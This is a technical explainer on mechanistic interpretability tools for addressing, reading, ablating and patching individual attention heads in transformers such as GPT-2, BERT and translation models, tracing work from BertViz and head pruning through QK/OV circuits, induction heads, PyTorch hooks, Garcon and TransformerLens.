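# Tools for reading and editing individual attention heads in transformer models

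## What an attention head is and how a place inside a model is specified

An attention head is one of the parallel units that a transformer uses to move information from one position in a text to another. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and they range from about a hundred heads in a small model to thousands in a large one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how, read the numbers that individual heads produce and overwrite them to see how the model's behavior changes. Since about 2019, they have built software for both tasks, all of which needs a way to specify exactly which numbers to read or overwrite.

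### The residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and a second for the translation. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most language models since have a single stack, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

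The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Each layer then adds to the vector at each position. The residual stream is the running sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, and it does no processing of its own.

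One layer, also called a block, makes two additions. With x for the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Early transformers did this after each block, and modern ones do it before (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The MLP is a small two-step network that processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only in the attention half of the block. After the last block, a final matrix converts each residual vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which turns any row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, converts the logits into probabilities.

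### Queries, keys and values

Each head has its own learned matrices. Three of them multiply the normalised residual vector at every position to produce three much shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The length of these vectors, known as the head width or d_head, is often 64 or 128. The query at one position and the key at another determine how strongly the first position draws on the value at the second.

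For position i the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position j and divides by the square root of d_head. Scores for positions later than i have to drop out, since the model would otherwise have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. In the original design the mask sets them to minus infinity; in an older version of the GPT-2 code, minus 10,000 did the job. Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and the mask understood, the whole procedure fits on one line:

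$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)V$$

Suppose the scores at the third token are 2, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the head's output at that position is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.09 times the second plus 0.24 times the third. The head's attention pattern is the table of these weights, with one row for each position. Each row of Z is the head's output at one position.

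The scores are divided by the square root of d_head to keep them from growing with the head's width. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_head, so at a width of 64 its typical size would be 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

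### Why a layer's output is a sum over heads

The 2017 paper presents the last step of an attention layer as a concatenation: lay the outputs of all H heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one output matrix, W_O. On that description the heads look entangled, because a single matrix mixes them all. They are separable all the same. Each row of W_O multiplies exactly one entry of the long vector, and each entry belongs to exactly one head. So one can cut W_O into H slices of d_head rows each, one slice per head, and write

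$$[z^1, z^2, \ldots, z^H]\,W_O + b_O \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} z^h W_O^h + b_O$$

where z^h is the output of head h. Elhage and colleagues made this rewriting the basis of their analysis. Engineers keep the concatenated form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than many small ones. But the sum is what justifies talk of removing "a head" at all: take out one term and the others in that layer stay exactly as they were.

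The bias b_O is a fixed vector that belongs to the layer as a whole, so the layer still adds it when every head is zeroed. Many presentations leave biases out, and Ferrando and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama, PaLM and OLMo have none in their attention matrices. GPT-2 does have them, including one on each value vector. Because the weights in each row of the attention pattern sum to one, the value bias adds the same constant to the head's output whatever the text. Zeroing a GPT-2 head therefore removes this constant as well as the part of the output that depends on the input.

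People describe two different vectors as a head's "output", and the literature has no settled names for them. The head output is z^h, which has d_head entries and comes before the projection. The head contribution is z^h multiplied by the head's slice of W_O. It has the full width of the model and is what the head adds to the residual stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction, with a separate symbol for each vector. Elhage and colleagues call the first the "result vector" and the second the "output vector". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) writes the layer's output as a sum with one term per head, so its symbol for a head stands for the contribution. Anyone who moves between papers and code has to check which vector is meant.

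### The five parts of an address

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual practice model for this kind of work. Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers library, lists it as having 12 layers with 12 heads each, a width of 768 and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. The width is divided equally among the heads in a layer, so each head gets 768 / 12 = 64 numbers.

An address begins with the layer. Code counts from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth. But a layer holds many different arrays of numbers, and the second part of the address, the component, picks one of them. For a single text of ten tokens they have these shapes:

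| Component | Axes | Shape in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | text, position, width | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| Queries, keys or values | text, position, head, head width | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention scores and pattern | text, head, position, position | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 |
| Head outputs | text, position, head, head width | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Input to the output projection | text, position, heads end to end | 1 × 10 × 768 |
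| Head contributions, kept apart | text, position, head, width | 1 × 10 × 12 × 768 |
| Output of the attention layer | text, position, width | 1 × 10 × 768 |

Three of the seven rows have the same shape but quite different contents, so code that targets the wrong component will often run without an error message. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of the documentation for TransformerLens, an interpretability library that gives each such place a fixed name, lists the same name twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention layer's output. Zeroing the attention layer's output deletes what one layer added at that point, while zeroing the residual stream would delete everything the model had computed so far.

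The effect of setting a component to zero also depends on which component it is. A head adds nothing if its output is set to zero, but it still contributes if only its queries are. In that case every attention score becomes 0, so softmax gives all permitted positions equal weight and the head passes on the average of their values.

The third part is the head, which applies only to arrays with a head axis. The residual stream, for example, has no head axis. In some newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so each key belongs to more than one head. The order of the axes also varies. TransformerLens puts position before head in its queries, keys and values, while the old GPT-2 code in Transformers put head before position when computing attention.

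The fourth part of the specification is token position. Positions count tokens rather than words, so a long or rare word may take up several positions and shift the ones after it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write a head's place as [layer, head, position] and an MLP's as [layer, position]. Specifying a place in an attention pattern takes two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to.

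The fifth part is optional and narrows the address to a subspace, meaning one direction or a few directions within the vector. One might expect to name single entries instead, say number 17 of the 64. But a single entry of a head output has no special standing. Rotate the head's value matrix, apply the opposite rotation to its slice of W_O, and the head contribution stays the same while all 64 entries change. A direction survives such a rotation, provided one rotates it along with the rest. If u is a vector of length 1, h the activation at the address and s the activation at the same address in a run on another text, then

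$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (s \cdot u)\,u$$

takes out whatever h has along u, puts in what s has along u, and leaves the other 63 dimensions alone.

### Head 3 of layer 5

In GPT-2, the location "layer 5, head output, head 3" refers to entries 192 to 255 of a 768-entry vector (192:256 in Python, which excludes the end point). Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* forms this vector just before the output projection by joining the layer's twelve head outputs in order, so head h fills entries 64h to 64h + 63. Head 3's slice of W_O is rows 192 to 255, because GPT-2 stores that matrix with inputs as rows. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores inputs as columns, so in models that use it the same slice is a block of columns.

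The same head has different offsets earlier in the layer. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in one multiplication that returns 2,304 numbers per position, first all the queries, then all the keys, then all the values. Head 3's query is at indices 192 to 255, its key at 960 to 1,023 and its value at 1,728 to 1,791.

Silencing the head only at position 6 of a ten-token text, with positions numbered 0 to 9, sets 64 numbers to zero. Nothing changes in layers 0 to 4, in the other eleven heads of layer 5, or in head 3's own attention pattern. The projection spreads the change over the full width, so up to 768 numbers of the residual stream at position 6 change, as does the input to layer 5's MLP at that position. From layer 6 on, later positions can attend to position 6, so the change can reach positions 7, 8 and 9. Positions 0 to 5 don't change in any layer, because the mask keeps them from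 attending to later positions. The model predicts the eleventh token at position 9, so that prediction can shift only if heads in later layers carry the difference there from position 6.

Silencing the head at all ten positions edits 640 numbers. The residual stream can then change at every position from layer 5 onward, including directly at position 9, and so can every prediction. If the model generates more text, each new token adds a position, and an edit to "all positions" has to cover those too. If a tool applies the edit only to the prompt's positions, the head will work normally for the rest of the text.

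The first edit tests whether the model depends on what the head contributes at this one token, while the second tests whether it depends on the head anywhere in the text.

### Reading, removing and replacing

Once a researcher has specified an address, they can read the numbers there by copying them without changing the run, remove them by overwriting them with uninformative values, or replace them with specific other values.

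Reading comes cheapest, and it cannot by itself establish that a head matters. It shows that a certain pattern occurred in a run that also produced a certain prediction. A head may put nine tenths of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case hardly anything moves. Or it may add a large contribution in directions that no later layer uses. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, put the difference as one between observing correlations and testing causes, and still count attention maps as useful for forming hypotheses. An intervention runs the same model on the same text with one thing changed. In the notation of causal inference, where do(a = ã) means "force activation a to take the value ã", the effect is

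$$\mathrm{effect} = \mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde a))\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's output on text x, and diff is the chosen measure of change, often a difference in logits. Because the text and weights stay fixed, only the edit can have caused the difference.

Removing an activation is called ablation, and what to put in its place is an open question. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because nothing in training makes zero mean "no information", and later layers may never have received such an input. Using the activation's average over many texts, or its value from a run on a different text, keeps the model closer to its usual range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that both of these methods remove what varies across the chosen texts and preserve what is constant in them,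 such as generic grammar. In GPT-2, the constant part includes the value bias. This selective removal is usually what someone studying a narrow task wants, but it makes the result depend on the choice of texts.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the first prompt and save its activations, then run the second with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and name a landmark, so an effect points to the part of the model that handles which landmark it is. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead locates where the model represents the language.

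Ablation with a value from another text overlaps with activation patching, and Miller and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. The methods differ mostly in aim, and therefore in the direction of copying. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one shows which are necessary for the model's behaviour, while copying from clean into corrupted shows which are sufficient to restore it. If the right answer requires two heads together, breaking either one ruins the answer and restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so the first test finds both heads and the second finds neither. If either head alone is enough, the first test finds neither and the second finds both.

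That second case occurs in real models, where some heads stay inactive until another head stops working and then compensate for part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. If removing a head changes the output, that is good evidence that the head contributed to it on those prompts, but little change is much weaker evidence that it did not.

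An address alone does not define an experiment. Miller and colleagues list six further choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to edit a component or only the connection between two of them, the substitute value, the token positions, the direction of the edit, and whether to edit the components under study or all the others. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two agreed on all six. In their own tests, seemingly minor changes to these choices changed the scores a great deal. These results favor tools that make every choice explicit, including those a user would otherwise leave at a default.

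### Two kinds of precision, and what ease of use covers

"Precise" can mean two unrelated things when people apply it to such a tool. Granularity is how small a part of the model the tool can address, from a whole layer down to one direction in one head at one token. Fidelity is how closely the numbers in the instrumented model match those of the original. (Miller and colleagues use "fidelity" for something else, the similarity between an ablated model's output and the full model's.)

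Fidelity becomes a problem because many tools rebuild the model in a form that is easier to take apart. A tool may keep the head contributions separate and add them up afterwards, or fold the weights of a normalisation step into the matrix that follows it. These changes are mathematically exact, but computers round after every operation, so changing the order of operations slightly changes the results. A rebuilt model can also contain errors. The basic check is to run the same text through both versions with no edit and compare the logits. Fidelity is independent of how small a part of the model a tool can target. A tool that can target single directions may use a copy that no longer matches the original, while one that uses the unmodified original may offer nothing smaller than whole layers.

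Testing a model in finer detail takes more computation. Testing GPT-2 small one layer at a time takes 12 runs per text, testing one head at a time takes 144, and testing one head at one position at a time takes 1,440 for a ten-token text. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse tests and running finer ones only where something turns up. Finer detail can also require more memory. For a full-length text of 1,024 tokens, the attention patterns of all 144 heads contain about 151 million numbers, more than the model's roughly 124 million weights. The head outputs contain 9.4 million numbers, and storing each head's contribution separately takes about 113 million.

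Ease of use depends partly on how many lines of code an edit like the one to head 3 above takes, and whether the researcher has to work out the offset 192 by hand. It also depends on how many models the same code works for, since model families name and arrange their parts differently. Speed matters too, both how much slower the instrumented model runs and how many edits fit into one run. Hardware limits which models a researcher can study, since GPT-2 small fits on a laptop but the largest open models need several data-centre GPUs even to read a single head.

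## Attention maps and the first head removals, 2019–2020

In 2019, researchers nearly always read a head by looking at its attention pattern, which a transformer computes as part of its normal operation. They called a picture of this pattern an attention map.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source viewer for the attention maps of GPT-2 and BERT. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words, so each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. BertViz has three views. The attention-head view, which Vig adapted from a 2017 viewer by Llion Jones, prints the text in two columns and draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to, with heavier lines for larger weights. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with one row per layer, which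 helps because the larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads and so produces 384 patterns for every text. The neuron view shows the query and key vectors and their entry-by-entry products, so a user can see which entries make a score high.

One of Vig's examples is a GPT-2 head that seems to link pronouns to people. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the word "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig offered the head as a possible source of gender bias, but he did not test whether altering it would change GPT-2's continuation. BertViz could display attention but not edit it. Vig left editing attention weights or single neurons to future work, though a few viewers for other models already let users edit attention weights.

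In another head, attention decreases steadily with distance, and Vig traced this to a few entries in the query and key vectors. He suggested that altering them might make the head attend over longer or shorter distances. The earlier caution about single entries also applies here, because rotating a GPT-2 head's queries and keys together changes every entry without changing any score.

### A head that finds direct objects

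A viewer shows one text at a time, and a head that links verbs to their objects in three sentences may not do so in a fourth. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues instead scored heads over a whole corpus. They used the smaller version of BERT, which has 144 heads, and newspaper text labeled with the grammatical relations between words. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. BERT splits about 8% of the words into several tokens, so they first summed the weights going to a word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them.

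Layer 8, head 10 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. The best fixed rule, which always picks the word two places to the left, got 40.0%. Results for other relations were weaker. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and a fixed rule scored 70.2%. No single head did well across all grammatical relations. The best got 34.5% of them right, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word.

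These accuracies measure how well a pattern matches a linguist's annotation, but not whether BERT's predictions depend on the match. In Clark and colleagues' data, more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. That token usually occurs twice in a 128-token text, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64. Yet the gradients showed that changing the attention to separators would hardly change BERT's output. Clark and colleagues guessed that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator.

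### The dispute over attention as explanation

People had been using attention maps to explain predictions, usually by highlighting the words with the largest weights. The studies that tested this practice mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states to produce one vector for a classifier, so each text has a single set of weights instead of a pattern for each of 144 heads.

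Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to that word and the change in output when they deleted it. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, it stayed below 0.15. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, τ against gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the recurrent network's state at each word already mixes in other words, so a weight on the state at "waste" does not apply to that word alone.

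They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In the other, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found some that were almost maximally different. For one negative film review, the original weights were mostly on "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. But in hospital notes that the model had classed as diabetic, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in those notes are enough to identify the condition.

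Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever those vectors hold. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in most cases it did not change the predicted class. They also removed items in order until the class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking reflects importance. In every model with a network that mixed neighbouring words, ranking by gradient changed the class with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

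Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without a model that would produce them. An average film review had 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve, so it was unsurprising that they could find substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible.

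Wiegreffe and Pinter first set all attention weights equal and retrained the models. On two news datasets the models did almost as well as before, so these tasks could not be used to test claims about attention. They then put each set of weights into a much simpler classifier that sees words one at a time. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this classifier. For comparison, they also trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention different. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The first two columns are hospital notes and the others are film reviews.

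| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly beat the adversarial ones on three datasets and matched them on the anaemia dataset, so the learned weights were not arbitrary, at least on these tasks. But weights can carry information about words in general and still misrank the words that drove a particular prediction, and the reply did not rebut the results of Serrano and Smith's removal experiments. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered use methods built for that purpose, such as gradients.

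None of the three 2019 studies tested transformer heads, and Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention among the cases they had left out. Jain and Wallace's diagnosis still applies to transformers. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so an attention map in those layers shows which positions a head draws on, not which words.

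### One switch per head

Removing a head avoids the question of what its map means. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave every head a mask variable ξ, equal to 1 in normal running and 0 when the head is off. In the notation used above, and leaving out the bias, the attention layer becomes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, z^h W_O^h, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

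The head-removal experiments used BERT, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a large English–French translation transformer. The translation model's encoder, the stack that reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. Switching them off one at a time produced a statistically significant change in translation quality for only eight, and for four of those the quality improved. In BERT, any one layer could be reduced to a single head without a significant loss of accuracy. In the translation model, one layer was an exception, the last one connecting the translation to the source sentence. Leaving it with one head lowered the model's BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation, by more than 13 points from a starting value of 36.

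Single removals say little about joint ones, since another head may cover for a missing one. Trying all combinations is out of the question with 144 heads, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads with a score that needs no removal at all:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here L is the model's loss on text x, and the derivative is the slope of the loss at ξ = 1, where the head is fully on. The slope approximates the effect of switching the head off, apart from its sign, and would be exact if the loss were linear in ξ. The absolute value keeps texts where the head helps from cancelling texts where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per text give the slopes for all heads.

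Michel and colleagues then removed heads in order of increasing score, a tenth of the total at a time. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more. This order worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head alone. Masking a head saves no computation, because the model still computes the head before multiplying its output by zero. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches and about 2% faster on single texts.

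### Gates that the model learns

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to switch off. They worked mainly with an English–Russian translation model with six encoder layers of eight heads, and multiplied each head output by a gate g that does not depend on the text. Ideally the training objective would include a penalty for every gate that isn't zero. But that count jumps from one whole number to the next, and gradient descent needs a smooth quantity. So during training they drew each gate at random from a distribution over the interval from 0 to 1 that puts some probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1, and penalised the probability of its being open:

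$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. In practice, nearly every gate's probability of being open ended up close to 0 or 1, so the finished model was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

Starting from a fully trained model, researchers used gates to switch off 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU on WMT, a standard translation benchmark. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they switched off 44 of 48 and lost 0.25. When they also put gates on the decoder's heads, for 144 heads in all, the WMT model kept its score of 29.6 with 75 heads and scored 29.36 with 58. A model trained from scratch with the same 58 heads scored 28.95.

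The heads that survived longest had roles that Voita and colleagues could identify, such as attending to the next or previous word or following a grammatical relation. In their review, Kadem and Zheng write that the heads attending to neighbouring words were among the least important, but Voita and colleagues' paper doesn't support that.

The two pruning figures measure different things. Michel and colleagues left the weights unchanged, so their result describes the model as trained. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over functions from the others. They observed this in some heads that attended to neighbouring words, which began to track grammar as well. Their ten heads are enough for a model that has been trained to work with ten, but switching off the other 38 in the original model could do far more damage.

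### The head_mask argument

Hugging Face made this kind of switch available to anyone who used its Transformers library, through an optional argument called head_mask. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, it took a table of 144 numbers. Silencing head 3 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small required no knowledge of offsets:

```python
mask = torch.ones(12, 12)
mask[5, 3] = 0
output = model(input_ids, head_mask=mask)
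```

After softmax, the library multiplied each head's attention pattern by that head's number in the table. A zero left no weight on any value vector, so the head's output was zero at every position. Fractions scaled the pattern down. Users could also compute the gradient with respect to the table, which is the slope in Michel and colleagues' score.

Hugging Face removed the head_mask argument in version 5 of its Transformers library, along with the function for deleting heads permanently. Some newer model families, such as Llama, never had the argument. Old code that relies on it needs a version 4 release and a model that supports it.

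Even where it works, scaling each head by a single number allows only coarse edits. The number applies at every token position, so it cannot silence head 3 at position 6 and leave the head active elsewhere. It also scales all 64 entries of the head's output by the same factor. If a head carries a word's grammatical number along one direction and its meaning along another, setting that factor to zero removes both.

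head_mask also doesn't let the user choose what replaces a head's output. It removes a head by multiplying its output by zero, so the replacement is always zero. Substituting the head's average output, or its output on a different prompt, requires storing a vector from other runs and inserting it at the right point in the computation, and head_mask has no input for such a vector.

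## Dividing heads into circuits and naming activations with hooks, 2021–2022

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two parts that researchers can study separately. One part determines which positions the head attends to, and the other determines what it copies from them. Experiments on these parts need access to intermediate values in the attention computation. Anthropic, the AI company where they worked, had built an internal tool for this, and much of its design carried over into the open-source library TransformerLens.

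### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Let x_i be the normalised residual vector at position i, written as a row. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries, and each head's W_Q, W_K and W_V have 768 rows and 64 columns. The score between positions i and j is the scaled dot product of a query and a key, so W_Q and W_K affect it only through their product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

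The same thing happens on the output side. If A_ij are the attention weights that softmax makes from the scores, the head contribution at position i is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V)\,W_O = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

where W_O is the head's own slice of the output matrix. W_QK is the head's QK circuit and W_OV is its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so in their paper the products are W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V. Like theirs, these formulas leave out biases. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which gives a different QK product for every distance between two tokens.

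Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers. A head can therefore read at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream through its values, and write to at most 64. Multiplying the OV circuit by the model's embedding and output matrices gives a table of how each token, when attended to, changes the logit of every output token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, that table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues advise keeping such products as two thin factors, A and B, which saves a lot of computation because the rank is low. For example, AB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BA, which is only 64 × 64.

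They used the table's eigenvalues to look for copying. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since even a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower some tokens' own logits.

One can separate the two circuits in a running model by saving every attention pattern from one run and forcing those patterns on the model in a second. Changes to the input in the second run then affect only what the heads copy, not where they attend. If the model has no MLPs or normalisation, fixing the patterns also makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

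The separation also explains some of the mistakes that small models make. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its OV circuit raises the probability of both words whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever preposition comes last, so the head also makes the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### An induction head, step by step

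Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a two-layer model, they found several heads that continue repeated text and named them induction heads. For example, a text might have "Michael" at position 5, "Jordan" at position 6 and "Michael" again at position 20, where the model has to predict what comes next.

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5. Its OV circuit adds to the residual stream at position 6 the information that the preceding token was "Michael".
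2. In layer 1, the induction head computes its key at position 6. Its W_K reads the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key encodes "comes after Michael".
3. At position 20, the induction head's query encodes "Michael". It matches the key at position 6, and most of the attention goes there.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Jordan" from position 6 to position 20, which raises the logit for "Jordan".

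In the second step, one head's output becomes part of another head's key, which is called K-composition. To write it as a formula, let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j and ignore normalisation. After the previous-token head has run, the residual vector at j is roughly e_j + e_{j−1}W_OV^prev. Putting that into the key side of the score gives

$$e_i\, W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top} \;+\; e_i\, W_{QK}\, \big(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^{\top} e_{j-1}^{\top}$$

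The second term compares the current token with the one before position j. For the induction head to work, this term must be large when the two tokens match. The corresponding effects on queries and values are called Q-composition and V-composition.

If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends mostly to the first token in the text, whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, so that their maps showed how much each position contributed. Even these maps would show that the previous-token head attends one token back, but not how it helps predict "Jordan". Understanding that also requires knowing which later head reads its output.

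They tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses a similar test to find induction heads in GPT-2 small. It repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens once, so in the second copy, the token that followed the current token's first occurrence is always 49 places back. Each head's score is its average attention to that position.

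Elhage and colleagues also measured composition from the weights alone, but their published diagram was wrong. They meant to compute the norm of the product W_QK(W_OV^prev)^T relative to the norms of its two factors. Their code reordered the multiplication to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for norms. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on another head that attends to the last several tokens.

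### What a PyTorch hook can reach

Researchers write most language models in PyTorch, which builds a model as a tree of modules. Each module has a forward method that computes its output from its inputs. A forward hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. Each time the module runs, PyTorch computes the output and then calls the hook with the module, its inputs and its output. If the hook returns anything other than None, that value replaces the output. A pre-hook runs before the module and can replace its inputs in the same way.

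These hooks can act only where one module ends and another begins. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, a single attention module splits the queries, keys and values into heads, computes the scores, applies softmax and joins the head outputs again. Most of these intermediate results are local variables in its code, out of a hook's reach. The joined head outputs do go into a separate module, the output projection c_proj, so a pre-hook there can silence head 3 of layer 5:

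```python
def silence(module, inputs):
    z = inputs[0].clone()       # [1, 10, 768]
    z[:, :, 192:256] = 0        # entries of head 3
    return (z,)

block = model.transformer.h[5]
handle = block.attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(silence)
output = model(input_ids)
handle.remove()
```

The researcher has to know the name c_proj and the offset 192, and that a hook receives its inputs as a tuple. In another model family the name is different and the offset may be too. Attention modules often return tuples as well, with the layer's output and the attention pattern as separate items. The *Common Hooks* documentation for Unseal, another hook library, describes a function for saving attention patterns that takes an extra argument specifying which item of the tuple to use. A hook of this kind cannot change GPT-2's attention scores before softmax, because the same module computes the scores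 and applies softmax.

### Garcon, a server for models too large for one machine

Anthropic's largest models did not fit on one computer, so the company built Garcon (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which loads a model onto a server with as many GPUs as it needs. A researcher connects to the server from a notebook and can attach functions to the model's named "probe points", such as layers.4.mlp.post_activation. Each function receives the tensor at that point and can save it, return a replacement or return None to leave it unchanged, as with PyTorch hooks.

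Because the function runs on the server, it can reduce the data before sending anything back. For example, to find the texts that activate a neuron most, a probe can keep a running list of the ten highest values while the model processes millions of texts. Sending back the full activations for every text would make the search orders of magnitude slower. For the same reason, Garcon saves only what a probe specifies. Using a probe takes extra steps, since a researcher has to create it, run the model and then fetch the result separately. Elhage and colleagues added a simpler wrapper for experiments on a single text.

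Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended on Anthropic's own model code and computing systems, and the company did not release it. Anthropic's interpretability team used it for nearly all of its work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook.

### A model rebuilt around named points

Neel Nanda, who had worked on both papers, left Anthropic and found little open-source software for this kind of research. In 2022 he wrote EasyTransformer, which he later renamed TransformerLens. He wanted researchers to get from an idea for an experiment to its result as quickly as possible, and he focused on small models that they could run in a free online notebook. The description of version 1.0.0 credits Garcon for the library's core features.

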